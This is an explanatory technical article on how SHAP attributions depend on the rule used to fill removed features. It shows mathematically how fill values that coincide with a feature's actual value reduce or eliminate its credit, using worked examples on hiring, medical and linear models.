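# How SHAP attributions are distorted when removed features are filled with coinciding values, and what other baselines change

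## How SHAP removes a feature and fills the gap

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature, such as a patient's age or an applicant's income, a number for how far that feature pushed the prediction up or down. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, building on a rule for dividing credit that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) describe Shapley values as the de facto standard for explaining models that work on tables of data, such as those behind fraud checks and credit scores.

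SHAP measures a feature's effect by removing the feature and seeing how the model's output changes. Most models cannot run with a missing input, so SHAP replaces the removed value with another, and the explanation can depend heavily on which value it uses.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee describe a thought experiment in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). A model trained on health records has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and it predicts a high risk for a patient with a reading of 0, which would be fatal. Someone then explains the prediction with a method that replaces missing features with 0, a common choice. The method gives blood sugar an importance of exactly zero, because the reading was already 0 and replacing it with 0 changed nothing.

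The three researchers give this example for integrated gradients, a related method that multiplies each feature's score by the difference between its actual value and its stand-in value. SHAP gives the same result with the same stand-in because the model receives identical numbers whether blood sugar is "present" or "absent". The patient's record is the explained instance, the input whose prediction someone wants to explain, written $x$. The row of zeros is the baseline, written $b$.

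### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule comes from game theory, where nobody has to worry about missing inputs. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit on a given day, $v(S)$, depends on the set $S$ of employees who turn up. How much of the profit does each employee deserve? A single comparison won't settle it, since the same person may add a lot to one team and nothing to another. Shapley's answer is to take every group that employee $i$ does not belong to, work out how much the profit rises when $i$ joins, and take a weighted average of the rises:

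$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ players, and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The fraction looks worse than it is. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are there before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average rise in profit at the moment when $i$ walks in. With two players there are only two possible orders, and the formula shrinks to

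$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with a certain set of four properties. Players who contribute equally get equal credit, a player who never changes the profit gets none, and the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the credits for each. The remaining property, efficiency, is the one that matters most for what follows: the credits add up to everything there is to share,

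$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

In SHAP the players are features. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep their values from the explained instance while the others drop out. With all features in place, $v(N)$ is the model's prediction $f(x)$, and with none in place, $v(\varnothing)$ is a reference output. The credits therefore sum to the prediction minus the reference output. This total doesn't reveal whether a feature got no credit, because the remaining features then share the whole difference.

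### From a model to a value function

A model can't run with some of its features missing, the way a company can open with half its staff at home. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Explaining by Removing* that a model is a function of a complete set of feature values, whereas an explanation by removal needs a function of those values and a choice of which ones count. The result must not depend on the values that don't count. Whoever computes the explanation has to construct this function, called the value function $v(S)$, because the Shapley formula doesn't specify how to build it.

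One way to remove features is to train a separate model on every subset of them. Some early work did this, but 20 features already require about a million models, and the explanation would then describe all of them rather than the one in use. The usual option is to keep the one model and feed it hybrid inputs, in which the features in $S$ take their values from the explained instance and a procedure called a filling rule supplies the rest.

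In an example from *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019), a moving company scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features: whether they are male and whether they are good lifters. The model recommends only men who lift well, so its output is the product of the two features, $f = \text{male} \times \text{lifter}$. The explained instance is a man who lifts well, $x = (1, 1)$, with output 1.

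Take the all-zeros baseline $b = (0, 0)$. With both features removed the model sees $(0,0)$ and returns 0. With only "male" kept it sees $(1,0)$ and returns 0, and with only "lifter" kept it sees $(0,1)$ and again returns 0. With both kept it returns 1. The credit for "male" is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and "lifter" gets the same by symmetry. The two halves sum to $f(x) - f(b) = 1$, as efficiency requires.

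If the baseline is instead $(1, 0)$, a man who does not lift well, removing "male" from the explained instance replaces a 1 with a 1. The model outputs 0 with nothing kept, 0 with only "male" kept, 1 with only "lifter" kept, and 1 with both kept. The credit for "male" is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0$, and "lifter" gets the full 1. The model still rejects every woman who applies, but this explanation does not show that. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same product function and pair of baselines as the running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and they regard both sets of credits as valid answers to different questions.

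### The main filling rules

Write $x_S$ for the values of the kept features and $\bar S$ for the set of removed ones. Filling from a single baseline means

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

The baseline is most often a row of zeros or a row of averages. Replacing each removed feature with its average value in the data is called mean filling. With either baseline, the model runs once per coalition, so this rule needs the least computation.

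Marginal filling uses real rows of data instead. It takes a background set of $n$ baselines $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(n)}$, usually rows of the training data, fills the gap from each in turn and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr) \approx \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data distribution, and $X$ is a random row from it. The fill values don't depend on the features that stay. If the coalition keeps a height of 150 cm, the value that replaces a removed weight may come from someone two metres tall.

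Conditional filling does take notice. It averages only over cases that agree with the explained instance on the kept features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

With many features, or with continuous ones, few or no rows will match exactly, so estimating this average in practice requires another model. Other rules fill the gap differently, for instance by drawing each removed feature's value uniformly from its whole range. Covert and colleagues catalogue 26 removal-based explanation methods, which use more than a dozen different ways of removing features.

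The moving company example shows how the rules affect one row. Of every ten applicants in Merrick and Taly's data, five are men who lift well, four are men who don't, and one is a woman who doesn't. Inputs are written as (male, lifter), and the explained instance is again $(1,1)$. The table's second column lists the hybrid inputs the model receives when "male" is removed and "lifter" is kept.

| Filling rule | Hybrid inputs without "male" | Resulting value of v({lifter}) | Credit to "male" | Credit to "lifter" |
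|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zeros baseline | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean filling | (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Marginal filling | (1, 1) nine times, (0, 1) once | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional filling | (1, 1) every time | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The credits in the last two rows are Merrick and Taly's figures, and the others follow from the two-feature formula. Every row uses the same model, applicant and arithmetic, and only the fill differs, so none of the variation in credits is sampling error.

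Some of these inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and a real model's output on them may be unreliable. The data contain no woman who lifts well, so $(0,1)$ is one such input. Mean filling produces an applicant who is nine-tenths male. The product function can handle that value, but a model trained only on 0 and 1 in that column could return almost anything. Conditional filling avoids both problems, because everyone in the data who lifts well is a man, so once "lifter" is known, "male" adds no information.

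The total credit also depends on the filling rule. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state the efficiency property for each kind of rule: with a single baseline $b$, the credits sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, and with a distribution, they sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output. For this applicant, the total is 1 under the all-zeros baseline, 0.55 under mean filling and 0.5 under the other two rules.

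### Where the rules came from

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used Shapley values to explain individual predictions by 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional filling. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional average. They then offered two optional assumptions to make it easier to compute:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \;\approx\; f\bigl(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr)$$

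Replacing conditional filling with marginal filling assumes that the features are independent, and replacing marginal filling with mean filling assumes that the model is linear. Three of the four rules in the table therefore come from one derivation, in which conditional filling is the definition and marginal and mean filling are successive simplifications. Real features are rarely independent and the models people want explained are rarely linear, so the rules give different results in practice.

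Marginal filling became the default in Kernel SHAP, the estimator from the 2017 paper that works with any model. *RelShap* (2026) describes this default version as its most widely deployed implementation. It is still disputed whether this shortcut is worse than the original definition. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that marginal filling is the better choice in its own right, while *shapr* favors conditional filling.

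Different fills produce estimates of different numbers, not better and worse estimates of one true number. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), each background set defines its own value function, and so its own target Shapley values. More computing time brings an estimate closer to its target but does not change the target. The user picks the target by choosing the background set, perhaps without noticing. With a background set of all zeros, a missing feature is set to zero, according to the SHAP package's documentation, and this is enough to reproduce the blood-sugar case.

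### Coinciding values

A coinciding value is a fill value that equals the feature's value in the instance being explained. The blood-sugar reading of 0 coincides with the baseline's 0, and the applicant's "male" coincides with the baseline $(1,0)$. Under a single baseline, a feature with a coinciding value gets zero attribution, however the model uses that feature.

With a background set, the problem is only partial, because a feature's value matches the explained instance in some rows and not in others. The share of rows that match is the coincidence rate, $\pi$. Nine of the ten applicants are male and five are good lifters, so for the explained instance $\pi$ is 0.9 for "male" and 0.5 for "lifter". The model treats the two features identically, yet marginal filling attributes 0.05 to "male" and 0.45 to "lifter". Merrick and Taly trace this gap to the mix of applicants in the data.

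LIME, an older explanation method, more or less prevents coinciding values in tabular data. When it removes a categorical feature, it draws a replacement only from the feature's other values. Covert and colleagues object that the replacement then depends on the original value, so the method has not fully removed the feature.

There is also a reasonable argument that a feature should get zero credit when its value equals the baseline's. Merrick and Taly read every attribution as a contrast that explains why the model gave this output for this input rather than the output it gives for the reference. If one man got a job and another didn't, being male wouldn't explain the difference, so it should get zero credit. Sarpong and Commey even list this rule as an axiom. They call it missingness, after a property in Lundberg and Lee's paper, but the original property is weaker. It denies credit to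 features that are missing from the input, and the patient's blood sugar was present, with a value of 0.

The contrast reading works when someone has chosen the baseline as a useful comparison. It is much less convincing when the baseline is a row of zeros chosen for convenience, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference point. A doctor looking at the patient with no blood sugar wants to know what drove the risk score, and comparing that patient with an imaginary one who also has no blood sugar doesn't help. The open questions are when the lost credit is an error rather than the correct result of an unhelpful comparison, and whether a different fill can restore it without giving the model inputs for which its output means little.

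## What the mathematics shows for fixed and sampled baselines

When a single baseline has the same value for a feature as the input being explained, that feature receives no credit, whatever the model is. With a background set, the lost credit depends on how often the background values match the input's value, and a few lines of algebra give the exact amount.

### A single baseline

Take any coalition $S$ that does not contain feature $i$. To get $v(S)$, the model runs on a hybrid input with $b_i$ in position $i$. To get $v(S \cup \{i\})$, it runs on an input with $x_i$ there instead. The other positions hold the same values both times. So if $b_i = x_i$, the model receives the same input twice and returns the same number twice:

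$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f(x_S, x_i, b_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_S, b_i, b_{\text{rest}}) = 0$$

This difference is the feature's marginal contribution to the coalition $S$. It is zero for every coalition, so its weighted average, $\phi_i$, is also zero.

Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write the Shapley formula out in full for three features, which makes the result easy to see:

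$$\begin{aligned}\phi_1 = {}&\tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[f(x_1,b_2,b_3) - f(b_1,b_2,b_3)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl[f(x_1,x_2,b_3) - f(b_1,x_2,b_3)\bigr] \\ &+ \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl[f(x_1,b_2,x_3) - f(b_1,b_2,x_3)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[f(x_1,x_2,x_3) - f(b_1,x_2,x_3)\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

The two inputs in each bracket differ only in the first position. If $b_1 = x_1$, they are identical and all four brackets equal zero, so the first feature's attribution is zero however the coalitions are weighted. More computing time would not change this, because there is no sampling error to reduce.

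The argument holds no matter how heavily the model uses the feature. If the model uses only that feature, the prediction equals the reference output, so every attribution is zero.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, give this result for baseline Shapley values as their Theorem A.3. They also show that the problem is wider than SHAP. Their Theorem A.1 covers every explanation of the form

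$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\,K_i(f, x, b)$$

where $K$ can be any function of the model, the explained instance and the baseline. When the two values coincide the first factor is zero, so $K$ makes no difference. Integrated gradients has this form. So do layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. That isn't obvious from how these two methods work, but Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, had proved that both amount to a modified gradient times the input, or times its distance from the baseline. SHAP needs a theorem of its own because its formula contains no such factor.

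Hsieh and colleagues call an explanation with this property "biased to the reference value". In their example, the baseline for an image is black, so every black pixel gets zero credit, even if the object in the picture is black. They prove a matching result for the deletion and insertion tests used to score explanations.

### Why no value can stand for "missing"

Ancona and colleagues point out that the value replacing a missing feature must come from the model's input space, so a real input can have the same value. This causes the distortion, because the model processes a 0 the same way whether it was measured or inserted to mean "absent".

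The ambiguity is worst for yes-or-no features, which have only two values. Whichever value the baseline uses, the feature gets no credit for anyone who has that value. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), a paper on simple neural networks, describes the case where each feature records whether some entity is present and the baseline is all zeros. Every feature equal to zero then gets a contribution of zero, which the paper calls "zero-baseline insensitivity". This matters because absence can be good evidence. If a patient's risk score is low because a symptom is absent, an all-zeros baseline will never credit that absence.

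With an all-zeros baseline, which people get zero credit for a feature can depend on how the feature is coded. Chen and colleagues explain a linear model's output for one man, using height, weight and gender as features. His gender gets zero credit if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the model's coefficients are changed to match. The two models give the same output for everyone, so the attribution changes only because 0 stands for a different gender.

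Ancona and colleagues observe that many neural networks return an output near zero for an all-zeros input, which makes that input roughly neutral, and they call the choice of zero as a baseline "reasonable, although arbitrary". But this neutrality describes the output for the whole input, and an all-zeros baseline can still coincide with any feature whose value is 0.

### Averaging over a background set

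Under marginal filling, the value function is the average of the ones that the $n$ background rows would give separately. Shapley credits add up across games, so the attribution is an average too:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_i^{(k)}$$

Here $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the credit that feature $i$ gets when row $k$ is the only baseline. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves this decomposition for SHAP, and Merrick and Taly build their method on it.

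Now split the rows into those that share the explained instance's value for feature $i$ and those that don't. The first group makes up a share $\pi$ of the background set, and each of its rows contributes exactly zero, by the proof above. Only the other $(1-\pi)n$ rows contribute anything, so

$$\phi_i = (1 - \pi)\times \bigl(\text{mean of } \phi_i^{(k)} \text{ over rows with } b_i^{(k)} \neq x_i\bigr)$$

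This holds exactly for any model. If $\pi = 1$, there are no rows to average over, and the credit is zero. Hsieh and colleagues had noticed that averaging over many baselines lowers the credit of common values without removing it, but left the size of the effect to future work. For exact matches, the credit is multiplied by $1 - \pi$.

We can apply the formula to the product function from the hiring example, $f = x_1 x_2$. The input to explain is $(1,1)$, and the background contains each of the four possible yes-or-no rows once.

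| Background row | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For $x_1$, half of the rows coincide, so $\pi = 0.5$. The mean credit over the other two rows is $(0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$, so $x_1$ receives $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. Merrick and Taly report the same figure for a method that draws every fill value uniformly, which is equivalent here. The two credits sum to 0.75, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average output of 0.25, as efficiency requires.

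With the moving company's actual applicants, the credits were 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "lifter", which match the formula. Nine of the ten applicants are men. The tenth is not, and also doesn't lift well, so that row adds only half a point to "male", and the credit is $0.1 \times 0.5$. Five of the ten applicants don't lift well. Four of them are men and add a full point each to "lifter", and the fifth adds half a point. The average is 0.9, so the credit for "lifter" is $0.5 \times 0.9$. "Male" gets less credit because fewer rows contribute to it, and because the one that does contributes less than the average row does for "lifter". Changing the background usually changes the other factor as well as $1 - \pi$, so $1 - \pi$ shouldn't be read as a discount on a fixed amount.

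Merrick and Taly also consider a company that hires every man and no woman, so its model is just $f = \text{male}$. Under marginal filling, a male applicant gets a credit of 0.10 for "male" and nothing for "lifter". The split is correct, since "male" gets all the credit, but 0.10 looks tiny for a feature that decides every case. The credit is small because nine out of ten comparisons are with other men, and in those the model's output doesn't change.

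### How a strong feature can rank below a weak one

In a linear model the credits are simple enough to write down directly. If the output is a constant plus $\beta_j x_j$ for each feature, then swapping $x_i$ for $b_i^{(k)}$ always changes the output by $\beta_i(x_i - b_i^{(k)})$, whatever the other features are. Averaging over the background set gives

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average in the background set. For someone who has a yes-or-no trait, $x_i = 1$ and the average is the share of people who have it, which is $\pi$. The credit is then $\beta_i(1-\pi)$.

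Suppose the model adds 10 points for a trait that 95% of people have and 2 points for a trait that 10% have. Someone with both gets

$$\phi_1 = 10 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 \times (1 - 0.10) = 1.8$$

The trait with five times the coefficient gets less than a third of the credit. This reversal comes entirely from how common the two traits are. The example involves no feature interactions, correlations, or unusual inputs absent from the model's training data.

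The reversal also occurs only for people who have both traits. Someone with only the common trait gets 0.5 for it and $2 \times (0 - 0.10) = -0.2$ for lacking the rare one, so the strong feature ranks first. Someone without the common trait gets $10 \times (0 - 0.95) = -9.5$ for it, the largest credit in magnitude in any explanation from this model. Averaging the absolute credits over the whole population gives 0.95 for the common trait and 0.36 for the rare one, which again ranks the strong feature first. A global ranking can therefore look correct even though everyone with both traits gets an explanation that reverses the order.

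Whether the individual ranking is wrong depends on what someone wants from it. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, each dollar in one investment returns 1.05 dollars after ten years, and each dollar in another returns 10. An investor with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second ends up with 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. The second investment is the better place for the next dollar, but the first produced most of the money. Coefficients measure the return on each additional dollar, while contributions measure how much each investment produced, so the two rankings can differ without either being wrong. The investor's ranking follows from how much money is in each investment, whereas the ranking of the two traits depends on what other people are like.

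### Zero credit without a coinciding value

A feature can also get zero credit because its effects cancel. Suppose a fraud model flags a purchase when either the card or the delivery address is foreign, but not both. Both are foreign in the explained purchase and neither is in the baseline, so the model flags neither purchase. Adding "foreign card" to an empty coalition raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after "foreign address" lowers the output from 1 to 0. The card's credit is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$, although neither feature matches its baseline value and adding the card changed the output both times.

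Cancellation can happen across background rows too. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the function $f = \cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At $x_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}$, the credit for $x_1$ is zero. Hardly any background values equal $\tfrac{1}{4}$, but some raise the output and others lower it, and these changes average to zero. The paper uses the example to correct a common misreading, that a zero at one input means the model ignores the feature. It recommends checking how much a feature's Shapley values vary over the whole dataset. This would usually also reveal when a zero comes from a coinciding value, because people with a different value get non-zero credit, but it doesn't correct the explanation for the individual case.

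Theorem A.2 of Hsieh and colleagues describes another case of cancellation. It covers averages over baselines in which $K$ doesn't depend on the baseline:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[(x_i - b_i)\,K_i(f,x)\bigr] = (x_i - \mathbb{E}[b_i])\,K_i(f,x)$$

The credit is zero when the feature equals the average of the baselines, even if no single baseline has that value. Marginal filling in a linear model has this form, with $K_i = \beta_i$. An income of 50,000 against background incomes of 40,000 and 60,000 gets a positive credit from one row, an equal negative credit from the other, and zero overall.

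Mean filling also gives zero credit to an income of 50,000, because its single baseline has the same income. For a yes-or-no trait that 95% of people have, the mean is 0.95, which never equals anyone's actual value. Even so, in the linear model mean filling gives someone with the trait a credit of $10 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.5$, the same reduced credit as marginal filling. Marginal filling changes the trait from 1 to 0 in 5% of rows and leaves it unchanged in the rest, while mean filling changes it from 1 to 0.95 every time. Switching from marginal to mean filling to avoid coinciding values therefore makes no difference to the credit, at least in a linear model.

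*Null importance* (2026) points out that a feature's Shapley value is zero if all its marginal contributions are zero, but a zero Shapley value doesn't show that the contributions were zero, because non-zero contributions can cancel out. Looking at the individual contributions reveals any cancellation. If they are all zero, the fill may coincide with the feature's actual value, or the model may ignore the feature. More computation with the same fill can't distinguish these two cases, so someone has to check the fill value or try a different one.

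### Close values and decision trees

Exact matches are rare for features such as income or body temperature, so for these $\pi$ is often close to zero and the formula predicts almost no loss. Values that are merely close have nearly the same effect. Suppose that a change in feature $i$ never moves the output by more than $L$ times the size of the change. Each marginal contribution is then at most $L\,|x_i - b_i|$ in size, and so is their average:

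$$|\phi_i| \le L\,|x_i - b_i|$$

With a background set, the bound is $L$ times the average distance between the feature's value and the fill values. A feature whose value is close to the fill values can therefore get only a small attribution, and one that matches them all exactly gets zero.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. They approximate the model with a polynomial, so each feature's attribution becomes a polynomial in the feature's distance from the baseline. They argue that a constant baseline may give too much credit to features far from it and too little to features close to it. In an image with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a black baseline, the distance is near 255 for a white pixel and near 0 for a black one, whether or not the pixel shows the object.

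In a decision tree, a fill value can act as a coinciding value even if it is far from the explained value. The tree's output depends only on which side of each split the input falls, such as whether age is above 40. If the explained value and the fill value fall on the same side of every split on that feature, replacing one with the other doesn't change the output.

Suppose a tree splits on age at 40 and 65, and the patient being explained is 50. Filling in 64 leaves the tree's output unchanged, while filling in 66 might change it a lot. If 60% of the background set is between 40 and 65, the working coincidence rate is 0.6, even if only 2% are exactly 50. Checking only for equal values will miss most coincidences. Many popular models sum the outputs of hundreds of trees. The credits also sum, so the formula applies to each tree separately, with a coincidence rate that depends on where that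 tree splits.

When a tree splits a yes-or-no trait at 0.5, filling with the mean is the same as filling with the majority value. Suppose again that 95% of people have the trait. The mean of 0.95 is on the same side of the split as 1, so the tree treats the filled value as 1. People with the trait get no credit for it, whereas a linear model would give them 5% of the coefficient. People without the trait get the full effect of switching from 1 to 0.

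### Small background sets

Each background row requires more runs of the model, so users often take a sample of the data, which can leave out rare values. If a share $p$ of the population has the explained value and someone draws $n$ rows at random, the chance that every row has that value is $p^n$. For a value that 99% of people have and a sample of 100 rows, that's $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. When every sampled row has the explained value, the feature's attribution is exactly zero for any model.

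In many of the other 63% of samples, the credit is too large. If a linear model has a coefficient of 10 on this trait and the background is the whole population, someone who has the trait gets a credit of $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. With 100 sampled rows, the credit depends on how many of those rows are people without the trait.

| Rows without the trait | Chance | Credit to the trait |
|---|---|---|
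| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.3 or more |

The background set needs 299 rows to bring the chance of an exactly zero attribution below 5%. Explaining many cases doesn't average out the problem, because users usually pick one background set and reuse it. If everyone in that set has the trait, each person explained who also has it gets zero for it, and the few who lack it get −10 each.

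A standard error can't show that the sampled rows contain no information about a feature. Merrick and Taly recommend confidence intervals, which they can compute because the attribution is an average over rows. These intervals are generally useful, but if all 100 rows have the same value for the feature as the input being explained, all 100 single-row credits are zero. Their spread is then also zero, so an interval computed from the spread has no width and the attribution looks as certain as possible.

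When the background set has to be small, Chen and colleagues suggest choosing its rows by clustering so that they cover the data better. Whether this helps with a 1% trait depends on whether the people without it form their own cluster, and they may well not if they are otherwise ordinary.

### Is the lost credit a bias?

Several of these papers use the word "bias", so its meaning needs some care. In statistics, an estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over repeated samples. Chen and colleagues note that marginal filling meets this standard for the marginal Shapley value as long as the background rows are independent random draws. In the table above, for example, the zeros in 37% of samples balance the overestimates in others, and the average is 0.1. More data would make the estimate steadier without raising its average, because the factor $1-\pi$ is part of the quantity that SHAP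 is estimating.

Researchers who speak of bias use another standard. Hsieh and colleagues call an explanation biased if a feature that matches the baseline must get zero credit, however important it is. Deng and colleagues call a baseline unbiased only if all the features are about equally far from it. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) call explanations with a single black baseline image biased because dark pixels get too little credit. They also call their own fast method biased, but in the statistical sense that it only approximates the true Shapley values.

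Complaints about coinciding values rest on the idea that removing a feature should actually remove it. Marginal filling falls short of this because it leaves the input unchanged in a share $\pi$ of the rows. But nobody can say what the right number would have been, since the model has no output for an input that truly lacks a feature. The nearest available substitute is the mean over non-coinciding rows, but this is another filling rule, and it measures the effect of changing the value to a different one. "Bias" here is therefore a claim about what the attribution should measure, which may be a good one but doesn't follow from the algebra.

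Defenders of the ordinary method can appeal to the contrast reading, under which a feature that matches its reference should get no credit. Research on how people explain things gives this some support. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which is otherwise critical of the method, draws on a survey by Miller, who found that people explain events by saying why one thing happened rather than another. Miller credits the idea to Lipton's 1990 work. On this reading, the credit of 0.5 for the common trait is right, because a trait that nearly everybody has does little to explain why this person scores higher than the average person.

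Some researchers make values coincide on purpose. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan. It's more useful to tell the applicant about things they can change, such as getting a high-school diploma, than about their age. They propose a baseline that matches the applicant on every unchangeable feature, so that all the credit goes to the others. Chen, Lundberg and Lee also choose a baseline that shares some of the person's features, for a model that predicts death within 15 years. When a 74-year-old man is compared with the general population, SHAP attributes his predicted risk mostly to his age and sex. When he is compared with other older men, sex gets no credit, age gets less, and physical activity gets much more. The researchers regard this as an advantage, because patients typically can't change their age or sex to lower their risk.

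In both of these convincing uses of a coinciding value, someone chose the comparison and knows what it is, but often that isn't the case. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) argues that when a method fills in removed features, the user can no longer see which value the explained instance is being compared with. A credit of 0.05 for "male" doesn't show that nine out of ten comparisons were with other men. A reader who knew $\pi$ could divide by $1 - \pi$ to recover the average effect of an actual change. The attribution alone isn't enough to do this, and when every row coincides, the effect can't be recovered even with $\pi$.

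The contrast reading doesn't address whether the model relies on the feature at all, though people do use SHAP to judge this. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, high values on protected attributes such as age or race indicate that they play a substantial role in a decision, which may raise legal concerns. The reverse inference, from a low value to a small role, fails whenever the fill coincides with the feature's actual value, which happens most often for members of the majority. The features that a person can't change are largely the ones that the law protects. A bank that follows Sundararajan and Najmi's proposal can tell a refused applicant something useful about diplomas, but an auditor who reads the same explanation will find a zero next to the applicant's age even if age decided the case.

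## What the mathematics shows for conditional filling

Conditional filling avoids impossible combinations of values, because each fill has to fit the kept features. But if the kept features predict the removed one well, the fill will often be close to the original value, and removing the feature then changes the prediction little. A language model that fills in a hidden word from the rest of the sentence can have the same effect by putting the original word back.

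### A coincidence rate for each coalition

Under marginal filling, a feature has one coincidence rate, whichever other features stay. Under conditional filling the rate depends on the coalition, because the fill comes only from cases that agree with the explained instance on the kept features. Write $\pi_S$ for the share of those cases that also have the explained instance's value for feature $i$. Let $m_=$ be the model's average output over the cases that share this value, and $m_{\neq}$ its average over the cases that don't. Then

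$$v(S) = \pi_S\, m_= + (1-\pi_S)\, m_{\neq}$$

Adding feature $i$ to the coalition leaves only the cases that share the value, so $v(S \cup \{i\}) = m_=$, and the feature's contribution is

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = (1-\pi_S)\,(m_= - m_{\neq})$$

This discount works as it does under marginal filling, except that its size now depends on the coalition. If the kept features determine feature $i$ completely, then $\pi_S = 1$ and the contribution is zero, no matter how the model uses the feature.

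The second factor also changes. Under marginal filling, the model's output changes only because the value of feature $i$ changes, but under conditional filling the other removed features change too, since people who share one trait tend to share others. A feature the model doesn't use can therefore receive credit because it carries information about features the model does use.

The moving company example shows both effects. When "lifter" stays, every applicant with the same value is a man, so "male" contributes nothing, compared with 0.1 under marginal filling. When nothing else stays, learning that the applicant is a man raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.556, because the only woman in the data doesn't lift well. "Male" gets no credit for this under marginal filling. Averaging 0 and 0.056 gives the 0.028 that "male" received under conditional filling.

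### Two correlated features

Take a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, $f(x) = x_1$. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Among people with a given $x_2$, the average of $x_1$ is $\rho x_2$, so the value function is

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = x_1, \quad v(\{2\}) = \rho x_2, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = x_1$$

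and the two-feature formula gives

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2$$

Marginal filling would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ credits of $x_1$ and 0, respectively. The table shows the conditional credits for the input $(1,1)$. Its last column gives the share of fills for $x_1$ that are within 0.1 of the original value when $x_2$ is kept.

| Correlation | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Fills close to the original |
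|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the feature that the model ignores gets 0.45, almost as much as $x_1$, the only feature it uses. The credit for $x_1$ never falls below half, because $x_1$ comes first in half of the orders, when there are no kept features from which to infer its value. A single baseline with a coinciding value doesn't guarantee $x_1$ this minimum.

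Correlation can also make coincidences rarer. For the input $(1,-1)$ at $\rho = 0.9$, the values filled in for $x_1$ cluster around −0.9, and almost none are near the original 1. As a result, $x_1$ gets a credit of 1.45 and $x_2$ gets −0.45. Conditional filling restores a person's original values when their features fit the usual pattern, but it exaggerates the credit when they don't, as in this example.

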